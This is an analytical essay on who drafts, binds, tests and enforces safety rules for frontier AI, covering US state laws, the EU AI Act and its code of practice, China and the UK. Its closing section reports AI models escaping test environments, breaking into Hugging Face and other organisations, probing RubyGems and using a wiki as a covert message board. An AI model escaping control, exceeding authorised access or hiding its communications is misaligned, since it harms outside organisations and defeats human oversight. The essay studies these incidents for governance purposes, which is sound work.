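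The argument is weaker for smaller catastrophes. Courts already deal with industrial accidents large enough to meet SB 53's thresholds, and the largest developers could pay claims of that size.

Americans can sometimes sue before harm occurs. Kagan describes how litigation delays housing and infrastructure projects whose permits require an analysis of environmental effects. Opponents can sue before construction because the law requires this analysis in advance. If Congress had required a comparable assessment before the release of a frontier model, campaigners might have been able to challenge an inadequate assessment in court. The limit on litigation therefore comes partly from the lack of such a statute and is not an independent cause of the split.

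### Legal threats and the choice of disclosure

Free-speech law gives legislators a reason to let companies choose their own words. In *The Right Not to Speak*, Calvert (2026) argues that California's required warnings on social media probably violate the First Amendment because they force platforms to express the state's subjective opinion. A law like SB 53 is less open to that objection because each developer describes its own policy, but a developer can then say very little. According to Bullock, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that covers its practices in cursory terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

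Pre-emption could also affect catastrophic-risk laws more than present-harm laws. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would displace state laws on developing AI models but exempt activities after a model's release, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Frontier laws mostly concern development, while many present-harm laws concern use. That division is not exact, though. A summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) lists California's law on disclosing training data among those the draft would override. Bullock expects it to also override a Texas ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly some child-safety rules for chatbots.

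This is the weakest part of the case, because the timing is wrong for California. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before Congress debated its moratorium on state AI laws, and he said he objected to the bill's design. New York's retreat fits better, because it came while the White House was attacking state laws.

Disclosure laws face lawsuits too. xAI challenged the training-data law. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to suspend the law and that the case is now before an appeals court.

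Present-harm laws have faced at least as much legal pressure. xAI sued over Colorado's anti-discrimination law in April 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. By July Colorado had replaced the law with a lighter one, and the lawsuit may have hastened the change. xAI also tried to block a Minnesota law against apps that make fake nude images, according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026).

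Legal threats alone are not enough to produce disclosure laws, because legislators retreated to disclosure for catastrophic risk but not for present harm. In September 2026 Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on children's online safety, and Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids* reports that they require AI companies to build guardrails against teenage suicide and self-harm.

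A federal override of state laws also would not necessarily let companies decide the content of the rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would go further. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte describes it as a uniform national standard that would replace a patchwork of state rules. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the bill also includes outside verification, penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and emergency orders against developers when catastrophe is imminent.

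### What the view predicts in other systems

Catastrophic risk has no victims in any country, so the absence of victims cannot by itself explain a split peculiar to the United States. The legal explanation also requires that American public bodies rely unusually heavily on victims to prompt them, and that the U.S. states that act without victims lack the capacity to write and check technical standards. If this explanation is right, developers should not dominate catastrophic-risk safeguards in places where officials can set rules in advance and have the staff to test compliance.

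| System | What the legal explanation predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One statute for both kinds of harm, as in the European Union | Public bodies control the same stages for both kinds, so the split is absent | Developers draft and test for catastrophic risk while public bodies do so for present harm |
| A party-state, as in China | Officials control all four stages for both kinds | Developers write and police their own catastrophic-risk frameworks while officials control present-harm rules |
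| A parliamentary state with a public testing institute, as in the United Kingdom | The institute tests models and Parliament makes its standards binding, so the split is absent or altered | Catastrophic-risk testing depends on developers' consent while present-harm rules are compulsory |

The prediction about China is the boldest. China has frontier developers but no independent state governments or courts that could block the party-state's rules. If those developers still produce their own catastrophic-risk safeguards, American law cannot be necessary for the split.

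The British prediction is less certain. A government with a parliamentary majority can pass a law more easily than an American president can, but it may choose not to. If Britain has no statute, that would be evidence against the idea that American institutions are needed to produce the gap, but it would not show whether a statute would close it.

If the same split appears in Europe or Britain, someone who thinks American law caused it could argue that American companies brought their frameworks with them. That argument is reasonable where local rules copy an American company's text and officials had no power to demand changes. It fails where officials could have written or rejected the text but left the content to developers, because American law did not determine their choice.

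## The case that the split would arise in any country

Two explanations imply that the split between producers would have appeared regardless of American law. The first is that only developers could examine frontier models closely enough to design safeguards for them, so governments everywhere borrowed the developers' text. The second is that regulators everywhere already had authority over harms such as discrimination and fraud, but none had authority over a model's dangerous capabilities. Both could be true, but they imply different remedies. A government needs its own experts and access to the models if the cause is a lack of knowledge, and a new statute if the cause is a lack of authority.

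### What developers knew and governments did not

Governments developed earlier technologies with society-wide risks, such as nuclear weapons, so officials could watch the work from the inside, but private companies build frontier AI. Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the advisory board of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told TIME that governments had protocols for communicating with each other but had none for OpenAI and Anthropic until 2023.

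According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose and how the model performed in internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Laboratories also learn what a model can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against its misuse can prepare, according to Lawfare. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, points out that developers can act on what they find by adjusting the training data or teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, while their customers can do neither.

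This kind of knowledge matters most for drafting and testing. Nobody can write a useful threshold for biological-weapons risk without knowing how to measure whether a model helps someone build such a weapon, though a legislature can vote for a rule and a court can fine a company without knowing this. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, judged that no robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities yet existed. Their group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They noted that regulators commonly draw on private expertise, and proposed that developers try out safety practices that could later become standards and then legal requirements.

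Events followed roughly that course. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic worked with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to develop the first safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that two years later both the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 called for such frameworks.

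Victims could describe most of the American present harms without access to a model, but some safeguards against present harm, like some against catastrophic risk, require access to the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering that data kept models from learning about biological threats, and other research in which it kept them from generating child sexual abuse material. Normally only the developer can inspect the data, so if private knowledge determines who writes a safeguard, developers should also have a large part in some safeguards against present harm.

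### What nine frameworks agree on

The best evidence for the knowledge explanation comes from CSIS, which compared six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code, the Seoul commitments and a model transparency law that Anthropic proposed. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. Nearly all also require security measures, such as protecting a model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run it.

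The nine texts differ in which models and risks they cover. The EU's computing threshold is lower than the one in most of the American bills, so it covers several times as many models. Epoch AI's estimates for May 2026 put around fifteen models between the two thresholds. The EU's AI Office can also designate smaller models, and the EU's code covers two risks that the American bills leave out, large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

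One would expect this pattern if governments had political views about AI but lacked technical knowledge of it. Legislators can decide that manipulation is a serious risk without seeing a model, but they cannot work out how to test for it without seeing one. The EU's code also requires outside evaluation of a model unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find adequate experts. The drafters evidently included the second exception because they thought qualified outsiders might be scarce.

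CSIS attributes the agreement to what it calls coevolution. Between the autumn of 2023 and 2025, the same companies, academics and civil society organisations worked on many of these texts, and some of the organisations shared funders. CSIS doubts that Europe exported its rules. It regards President Biden's executive order as the first internationally influential document on frontier AI, and says that EU negotiators used the order's computing threshold as a benchmark.

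The careers of three people show how ideas moved between governments:

- **Yoshua Bengio**, a pioneer of modern AI, publicly supported California's SB 1047. Soon after the veto he began chairing the EU code's working group on technical risk mitigation, where he argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". He also took part in a Shanghai forum on frontier AI safety that Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, hosted.
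- **Markus Anderljung** was a lead author of the 2023 paper on frontier regulation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Markus Anderljung* records that he worked on secondment in the UK Cabinet Office, advising on British AI regulation, and later became a vice-chair of the EU code.
- **Nitarshan Rajkumar** co-founded Britain's AI Safety Institute while advising the technology secretary, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. He left the civil service in August 2024 and became another vice-chair of the code.

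These careers support CSIS's account but weaken the claim that only developers could write the rules. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the code to 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. People outside the companies therefore had enough expertise to draft a detailed text.

However, Campos (2025) observed in *The EU Code of Practice* that few people know about frontier AI and even fewer know about managing its risks. Campos, who founded the risk-management group SaferAI, said the drafters held more than ten workshops with model providers. The finished code sets goals and leaves companies considerable freedom over how to reach them. This evidence is consistent with a more modest knowledge explanation, in which outsiders could decide what a framework must contain but still relied on each developer to write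 its own thresholds and run most of the tests.

### Old powers and new harms

The mandate explanation starts with the regulators that existed when ChatGPT appeared. A data-protection authority can investigate a chatbot that leaks medical records without first deciding what a frontier model is, because its authority covers personal data whatever the technology. Similarly, equality law can cover a biased hiring program, and consumer law can cover a deceptive product. These regulators also had staff, complaint procedures and penalties. Anderljung and colleagues cite the EU's data-protection regulation as an example of a law that already lets officials demand information from companies. On this view, other countries, like the United States, had no agency in charge of dangerous capabilities.

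China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued binding rules on generative AI that date from August 2023, a month before Anthropic published its framework. Zhang and colleagues explain that providers of services able to influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment covers areas including political values, discrimination and individual rights. They find that Chinese rules mainly address content and security harms, not catastrophe. The regulator could demand tests before release, but it used that power for the kinds of harm it already dealt with. This supports the mandate explanation over the knowledge explanation, because the regulator had access to the models.

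LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded, in short, that the American government could not track and license frontier models under existing law. It rated export controls among the more promising powers, but they generally do not cover software or data that a company publishes openly, so they would do little to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model's weights to the public. The memo rated laws on biological and chemical weapons as less promising. It covers only the United States, so it cannot show that other governments had the same gap.

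Officials can also lack information because no law lets them demand it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which an agency must know a model's training computation and capabilities to show that a law covers it, but cannot demand that information until it has shown that the law applies. New York partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to identify themselves in disclosure statements. Developers therefore know more than officials partly because of the law, and legislators can reduce that advantage.

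### Buying expertise and compelling access

Governments often regulate industries that know more than they do. Anderljung and colleagues point to licensing in aviation, power generation, banking and medicines. A drug company understands its product better than any official, yet it cannot sell the drug until it has tested it properly. Governments can also hire experts. When Rajkumar left the British civil service, Clifford credited him with much of the country's "enormous strides in state capacity in AI" over the previous 18 months, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

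Governments can also compel disclosure. Biden's order based the duty to report safety test results on the Defense Production Act, then 73 years old (Bloomberg Law, *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight*, 2023). LawAI reports that by late January 2024 the Commerce Department was demanding these results. The bureau that conducts the department's industry surveys had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994, so its earlier ignorance was partly due to a lack of interest.

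A defender of the knowledge explanation can reply that the order gave officials the results of tests that developers had designed and run. Drug regulators also rely on company trials, but they can judge those trials against methods that scientists have agreed on for decades, and frontier AI had no such methods in 2023. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that developers' control of drafting and testing should weaken as public institutes hire staff and testing methods mature. If that control does not weaken in a country with a capable institute, officials' lack of knowledge no longer explains it well.

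The export controls of June 2026 complicate the mandate explanation, because American officials did find an old power that covered a dangerous capability. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, in the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The department lifted the controls 18 days later. An inherited mandate was therefore enough to stop a model, but it did not provide the trusted, standardised evaluation process that War on the Rocks argues the United States still lacks.

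A harder objection is that legislators can create new mandates, as the EU did for the most capable models in its AI Act. Inherited law can explain why developers acted first, but not why they would still control the same stages years later in a country whose legislature had time to respond. That delay must have another cause, such as lobbying, fear of losing an economic race, or the American obstacles to legislation described in the rival view.

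### Copying and American influence

The texts in CSIS's sample may be similar only because governments copied one another, and the sample cannot rule this out. The six American state bills borrowed heavily from each other. Neither the Seoul commitments nor Anthropic's proposal is a law, so the EU's code is the only text that supports a binding law outside the United States. The sample includes no Chinese text. CSIS included Anthropic's proposal because the company wrote it to inform legislators, so some of the likeness between law and industry practice comes from how CSIS chose its sample.

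Defenders of the knowledge explanation can reply that governments copied selectively, keeping the procedures but changing the thresholds and the list of risks. We would expect this of officials who lacked only technical knowledge. But corporate lobbying could produce the same result. Industry complained, for example, that the EU code's requirement for outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act. The best way to separate ignorance from lobbying is to find officials who knew enough to set a standard and see whether they still left it to the companies.

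American influence is a problem for both explanations, because a split found abroad may have started in the United States. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine are American, if Google DeepMind is counted as American because of its owner. The others are Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Campos says that SaferAI co-wrote G42's framework. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that much of their discussion of regulating frontier models applied most directly to the United States. A European split could therefore be an indirect effect of American law.

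China has its own developers, but its safeguards did not develop in isolation either. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), written mainly by researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed a "yellow line", an early-warning threshold for dangerous capabilities, to complement and extend frameworks such as Anthropic's. Contributors to *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) include Zhou Bowen of the same laboratory, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large American developers.

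Defenders of a universal cause can reply that rivals would not borrow from each other without a shared need. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) notes that very different governments worry about the same dangers, namely cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. It describes their safeguards as emerging independently, but the shared authors and borrowed ideas make that doubtful. Agreement about the dangers also does not settle who should write the rules.

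The behaviour of Chinese developers is more informative. They knew their own models as well as American developers knew theirs, and three of them signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three had published one. Five other signatories hadn't either, so the failure was not peculiarly Chinese. It shows that knowing a model well is not enough to make a company write a safeguard. Public pressure, concern for reputation or the prospect of a law may also be necessary.

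One of the three, Zhipu, now called Z.AI, has since helped to write guidance on catastrophic risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by Concordia AI and Z.AI, offers protocols for developers who release their models' weights publicly. Chinese developers may therefore have been late to produce safeguards rather than content to leave them to the state. But by then they had several foreign frameworks to learn from, so their late start doesn't show that they would have written one unprompted.

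### What each view predicts

The predictions differ most clearly at the drafting and testing stages. If the knowledge explanation is right, developers would keep both stages even after a legislature acts, until outsiders know as much as they do. If the mandate explanation is right, the split would be complete until some public body gains authority over dangerous capabilities, and would then disappear. If the American-law view is right, public bodies in other countries would control both kinds of safeguard.

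| | Knowledge explanation | Mandate explanation | American-law view | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Altered: developers still draft and test under the AI Act | Present until the Act's duties began in August 2025, then absent | Absent | Only the knowledge explanation expects developers to keep drafting and testing |
| China | Altered or present: developers draft and test for catastrophic risk | Present until an agency gains authority over dangerous capabilities | Absent: officials control all four stages | Only the American-law view expects officials to control catastrophic-risk safeguards from the start |
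| United Kingdom | Altered: developers draft, but the public institute takes over testing as its expertise grows | Present: developers keep control while the institute lacks legal powers | Absent or altered: Parliament makes the institute's standards binding | Whether expertise is enough without legal powers, and whether Parliament acts |

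## Who writes and enforces the European Union's rules for the most capable models

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a general AI statute with duties for the most capable models and a public body to enforce them. This statute, the AI Act, has given European officials full control of two stages of catastrophic-risk safeguards. Legislators made the duties binding, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them. Independent experts and developers share the drafting, and developers still do most of the testing. If the lack of such a law caused the American split, European officials should control all of these stages.

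### How frontier models entered the bill

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use, such as hiring or policing, and contained no duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the national governments were already working on the bill. Parliament added duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. The separate tier for models with systemic risk emerged only in the final negotiations that autumn.

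That tier nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed regulating foundation models through company codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany had their own model developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules. In December, negotiators agreed on binding duties, with a code of practice to supply the detail.

This episode supports Huq's view that governments with valuable AI companies prefer to regulate them lightly, whatever their legal tradition. Three of Europe's largest governments wanted to leave frontier safeguards mostly to developers, although none of them faced the congressional deadlock or First Amendment constraints present in the United States.

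### Which models the law covers and what it requires

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, based on factors such as the model's abilities and number of users. California's SB 53 gives no official similar power over individual models.

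Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at the European level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

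The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

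None of the four duties sets a level of danger at which a company may not release its model. Legislators required companies to reduce systemic risk and left most of the detail to the code.

### Who wrote the code of practice

The AI Office appointed the 13 independent experts and, from September 2024, organised their work with the more than 1,000 other participants. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

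The workshops for model providers gave developers better access than most other participants had, and campaigners complained about this. Google and Meta publicly criticised the drafts in early 2025. The December draft had required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the March draft removed that duty and moved the risk to a list of risks to consider.

Lobbying may explain that change, but the Act itself may too. It defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate. The change brought the safety rules closer to a pure catastrophic-risk safeguard. Developers lost some arguments, including the one over outside evaluation.

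Developers therefore influenced the code but did not write it. The AI Office and a board of national representatives had to judge whether it was adequate, and the Act, as adopted in 2024, let the Commission write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. The Office and the board approved the code at the start of that month.

### What the safety chapter requires, step by step

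The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for general-purpose models as a whole, and its third chapter, Safety and Security, is only for those with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, a company that signs the safety chapter commits to a cycle of work that starts before a model's release and continues for as long as the model is in use.

1. **Write a framework.** The developer sets tiers of risk, decides what will trigger a test, and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives a complete, unredacted copy within five business days.
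2. **Identify the risks.** Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, including threats to fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each could cause harm.
3. **Analyse them.** The developer tests the model, including with open-ended tests for abilities nobody expected, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. After release it must give independent evaluators free access to its most advanced versions, including some with minimal safeguards, unless an equally safe model is already available to them. It may not retaliate against evaluators who act in good faith.
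4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The developer compares the results with its own tiers and adds a safety margin, since a test may fail to draw out everything a model can do. If the risk is too high, it must restrict the model, withdraw it or add protections before going on.
5. **Apply safeguards.** These include filtering training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, releasing it in stages and protecting its weights from thieves.
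6. **Report to the AI Office before release.** The model report covers the risks, the tests, the safeguards and any outside evaluation.
7. **Put people in charge.** The developer assigns responsibility for managing risk inside the company and gives those people enough money, staff and computing power.
8. **Report serious incidents.** The deadline is two days if an incident disrupts critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer keeps its safety records for at least ten years.

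The fourth step matters most for the producer split, because the company applies a standard it wrote itself. The experts required measurable tiers and a justification for each but did not say which tier is too dangerous. SB 53 also leaves that question to developers. But the European version gives developers much less freedom over procedure, and a regulator sees the full text.

### What the drafters borrowed and what they added

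Much of the code's procedure came from the developers' own frameworks. The table compares three elements of the code with the first versions of two American frameworks.

| | Developers' frameworks in 2023 | Code of practice in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When to test | Anthropic: after each fourfold increase in effective training computation, and every three months | The developer chooses and justifies trigger points, such as dates or amounts of computation |
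| When to stop | OpenAI: no release if the risk remaining after safeguards is "high" or "critical" | No release unless the developer finds the risk acceptable under its own tiers |
| Who sees the details | The public sees what the company publishes | The AI Office sees the full framework and a report on each model |

The drafters adopted the first two ideas with few changes, making them more general so that companies with different tests could all comply. The idea in the third row is new, because under the voluntary frameworks no official had a right to read the evidence behind a release decision.

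Other parts came from outside the AI industry. The seventh step divides responsibility into four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking independently that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) relates these measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries. The drafters could write this part without access to a frontier model, which weakens the claim that only developers knew enough to draft safeguards.

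Companies whose ideas the drafters had borrowed found it easier to comply. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained how its safety and security work matched the code days before enforcement began. That account does not show how much the company had already changed because it expected regulation.

### Who signed and what signing means

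About two dozen companies had signed by the start of August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral also signed, days after its chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list.

Meta refused to sign the code, objecting that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it accepted the rules on catastrophic risk but not those on transparency and copyright. This fits poorly with the idea that developers resist catastrophic-risk rules most. A company that already has a safety framework may find it easier to promise to follow one than to disclose what it trained its model on.

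The code is voluntary. A signatory can rely on it to help show that it complies with the Act, but the Act reserves the formal presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission can therefore still find that a signatory has broken Article 55, but it must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

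Meta is still bound by the same four duties as the signatories, because European legislators made them mandatory, but it must show by other means that it meets them. This is the main difference from the Seoul commitments, under which a company that didn't sign had no obligations.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses and banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The delay did not apply to the most capable models, and the Commission's powers over them started on schedule on 2 August.

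The Commission already had sole authority over general-purpose models. The main change for frontier developers is that the amendment also gives the AI Office sole authority over AI systems built on those models, if the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* treats this clarification as central to the law. One office can now examine both a chatbot and the model behind it, although national authorities keep authority over some specially regulated sectors. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on such a system, the office must say within four months whether it will.

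The European Union also specified how the AI Office may demand information about these systems, inspect premises and make a company's promises binding. These changes moved work from national regulators to Brussels and gave officials better tools for checking products, but developers still write the risk thresholds.

The Commission is still writing some of the enforcement procedure. In October, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) described a draft that would set a five-year limit for imposing fines. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, with a maximum of ten years. Companies under investigation could see the file only through outside advisers.

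### The Commission's powers and staff

Before August 2026 the AI Office could talk to developers but not compel them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents model providers, recalls the supervision that year as very cooperative. The office now has three powers over models, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as increasingly severe steps.

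The office can first demand documents and information. It can then evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to provide access. Finally, the Commission can order a company to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that a structured dialogue normally comes before such an order and lets the company offer commitments, which the Commission then makes binding.

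Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company can also be fined for refusing to answer a request for information. Giving misleading answers or denying access to a model can also lead to a fine.

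These powers go well beyond those of California, New York or Illinois. A European official can challenge a developer's judgement that a model is safe and keep the model off the market. Under SB 1047, that would have required a court case.

The staff is small for such powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in July. A New York Times investigation, summarised in October in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), put the AI safety unit at about 40. They oversee models from several of the world's richest companies, each of which releases new ones every few months. The amending law says the Commission should give the office enough permanent technical experts, but this statement is in the preamble and does not change the EU's budget.

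### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge of technology, said in an interview published on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week. Her account fits Mätzler's date and rules out a rival date of 29 August.

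The AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules, and asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety. Virkkunen wanted to know how these developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release.

These questions follow the code closely, but they cover what companies do, not whether their thresholds are strict enough. Because developers are describing their own conduct, their written answers are evidence of compliance only as far as someone can check them.

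Virkkunen did not name the recipients and said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies that had no informal dialogue with the AI Office. So in this first round, a developer could avoid a formal demand by cooperating. That is a sensible use of a small staff, but it treated the companies with the most capable models most leniently.

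The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its model testing. The channels could give it information that doesn't come from the developers, which it will need to check their answers.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluations, two of its models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. One was OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

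Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* treats the case as a real example of the systemic risk the Act was designed to address. The case is also a useful test of who learns about such an event and who can respond.

OpenAI was the first to know of its incident, and it told the AI Office and published an account. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before the public heard of them. In Anthropic's case, a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

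The European regulator therefore learned early about an incident that, as Pho reported, California's law did not cover. The European duty to report applies even without an injury, though it is vague about how serious an incident must be.

The AI Office could do little with the information at first, because its powers did not begin until 2 August. By October it had sent formal requests to both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the office did this after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission further asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder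 to monitor.

Others also acted. The evaluation organisation METR published an investigation in August, two days after the AI Office's first requests. A lawsuit in September sought a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI called the lawsuit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

#### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

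The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so the break-in fell into what Uuk, citing the New York Times, calls a murky area for enforcement. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape a test environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but that the duty may not cover future ones.

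The case for applying the Act is probably stronger because a released model was involved. The exemption would have been easier to invoke if only the unreleased model had been involved. This gap is serious because developers test their most capable models before release, often with fewer restrictions than customers will face.

#### What the AI Office did not hear from OpenAI

Later events showed how much the office depends on developers. On 11 September, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had not formally reported the incident. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

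Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported another case, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Euractiv says that it did not. Cornelißen writes that on 7 September, two days after OpenAI publicly acknowledged the incident, the Commission confirmed to Reuters that it had received a report. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so if there was one, it may have come only after the incident was public.

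Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the phrase "serious incidents" narrowly. If so, OpenAI decides in practice what the phrase covers until the Commission or a court corrects it. OpenAI was also the first to interpret the framework that applied to it in California, but it had written that framework itself, whereas legislators wrote the European phrase.

The Commission's tone has hardened. On the day the RubyGems evidence appeared, the Commission's spokesman said that developers should get their models under control and mentioned the power to recall them. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, nevertheless complained that enforcement fell short of what he wanted. By late November the Commission was still gathering information.

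### Who holds each stage

Independent experts wrote the code, which public bodies could have rejected, and each developer writes its own risk tiers and decides which risks are acceptable. The Commission can order a company to correct a weak framework. American states also have developers set their own risk tiers and limits, but without a detailed public code or a regulator that reads every framework in full.

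The European Parliament and the national governments enacted Article 55, which is binding even on companies that refused to sign the code. Signing affects only how a company shows that it complies.

Developers still control most testing. They run the evaluations before release and choose the outside evaluators. An open letter from the Future Society and other groups, which Uuk summarises, points out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to verify even the amount of computation a company reports, which helps determine whether the duties apply. But Cornelißen reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both.

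The Commission enforces the rules, and developers cannot opt out. No US state attorney general has comparable authority over a frontier model. The Commission has so far used only the first of its three powers, so it is unknown whether it would order a recall or impose a large fine.

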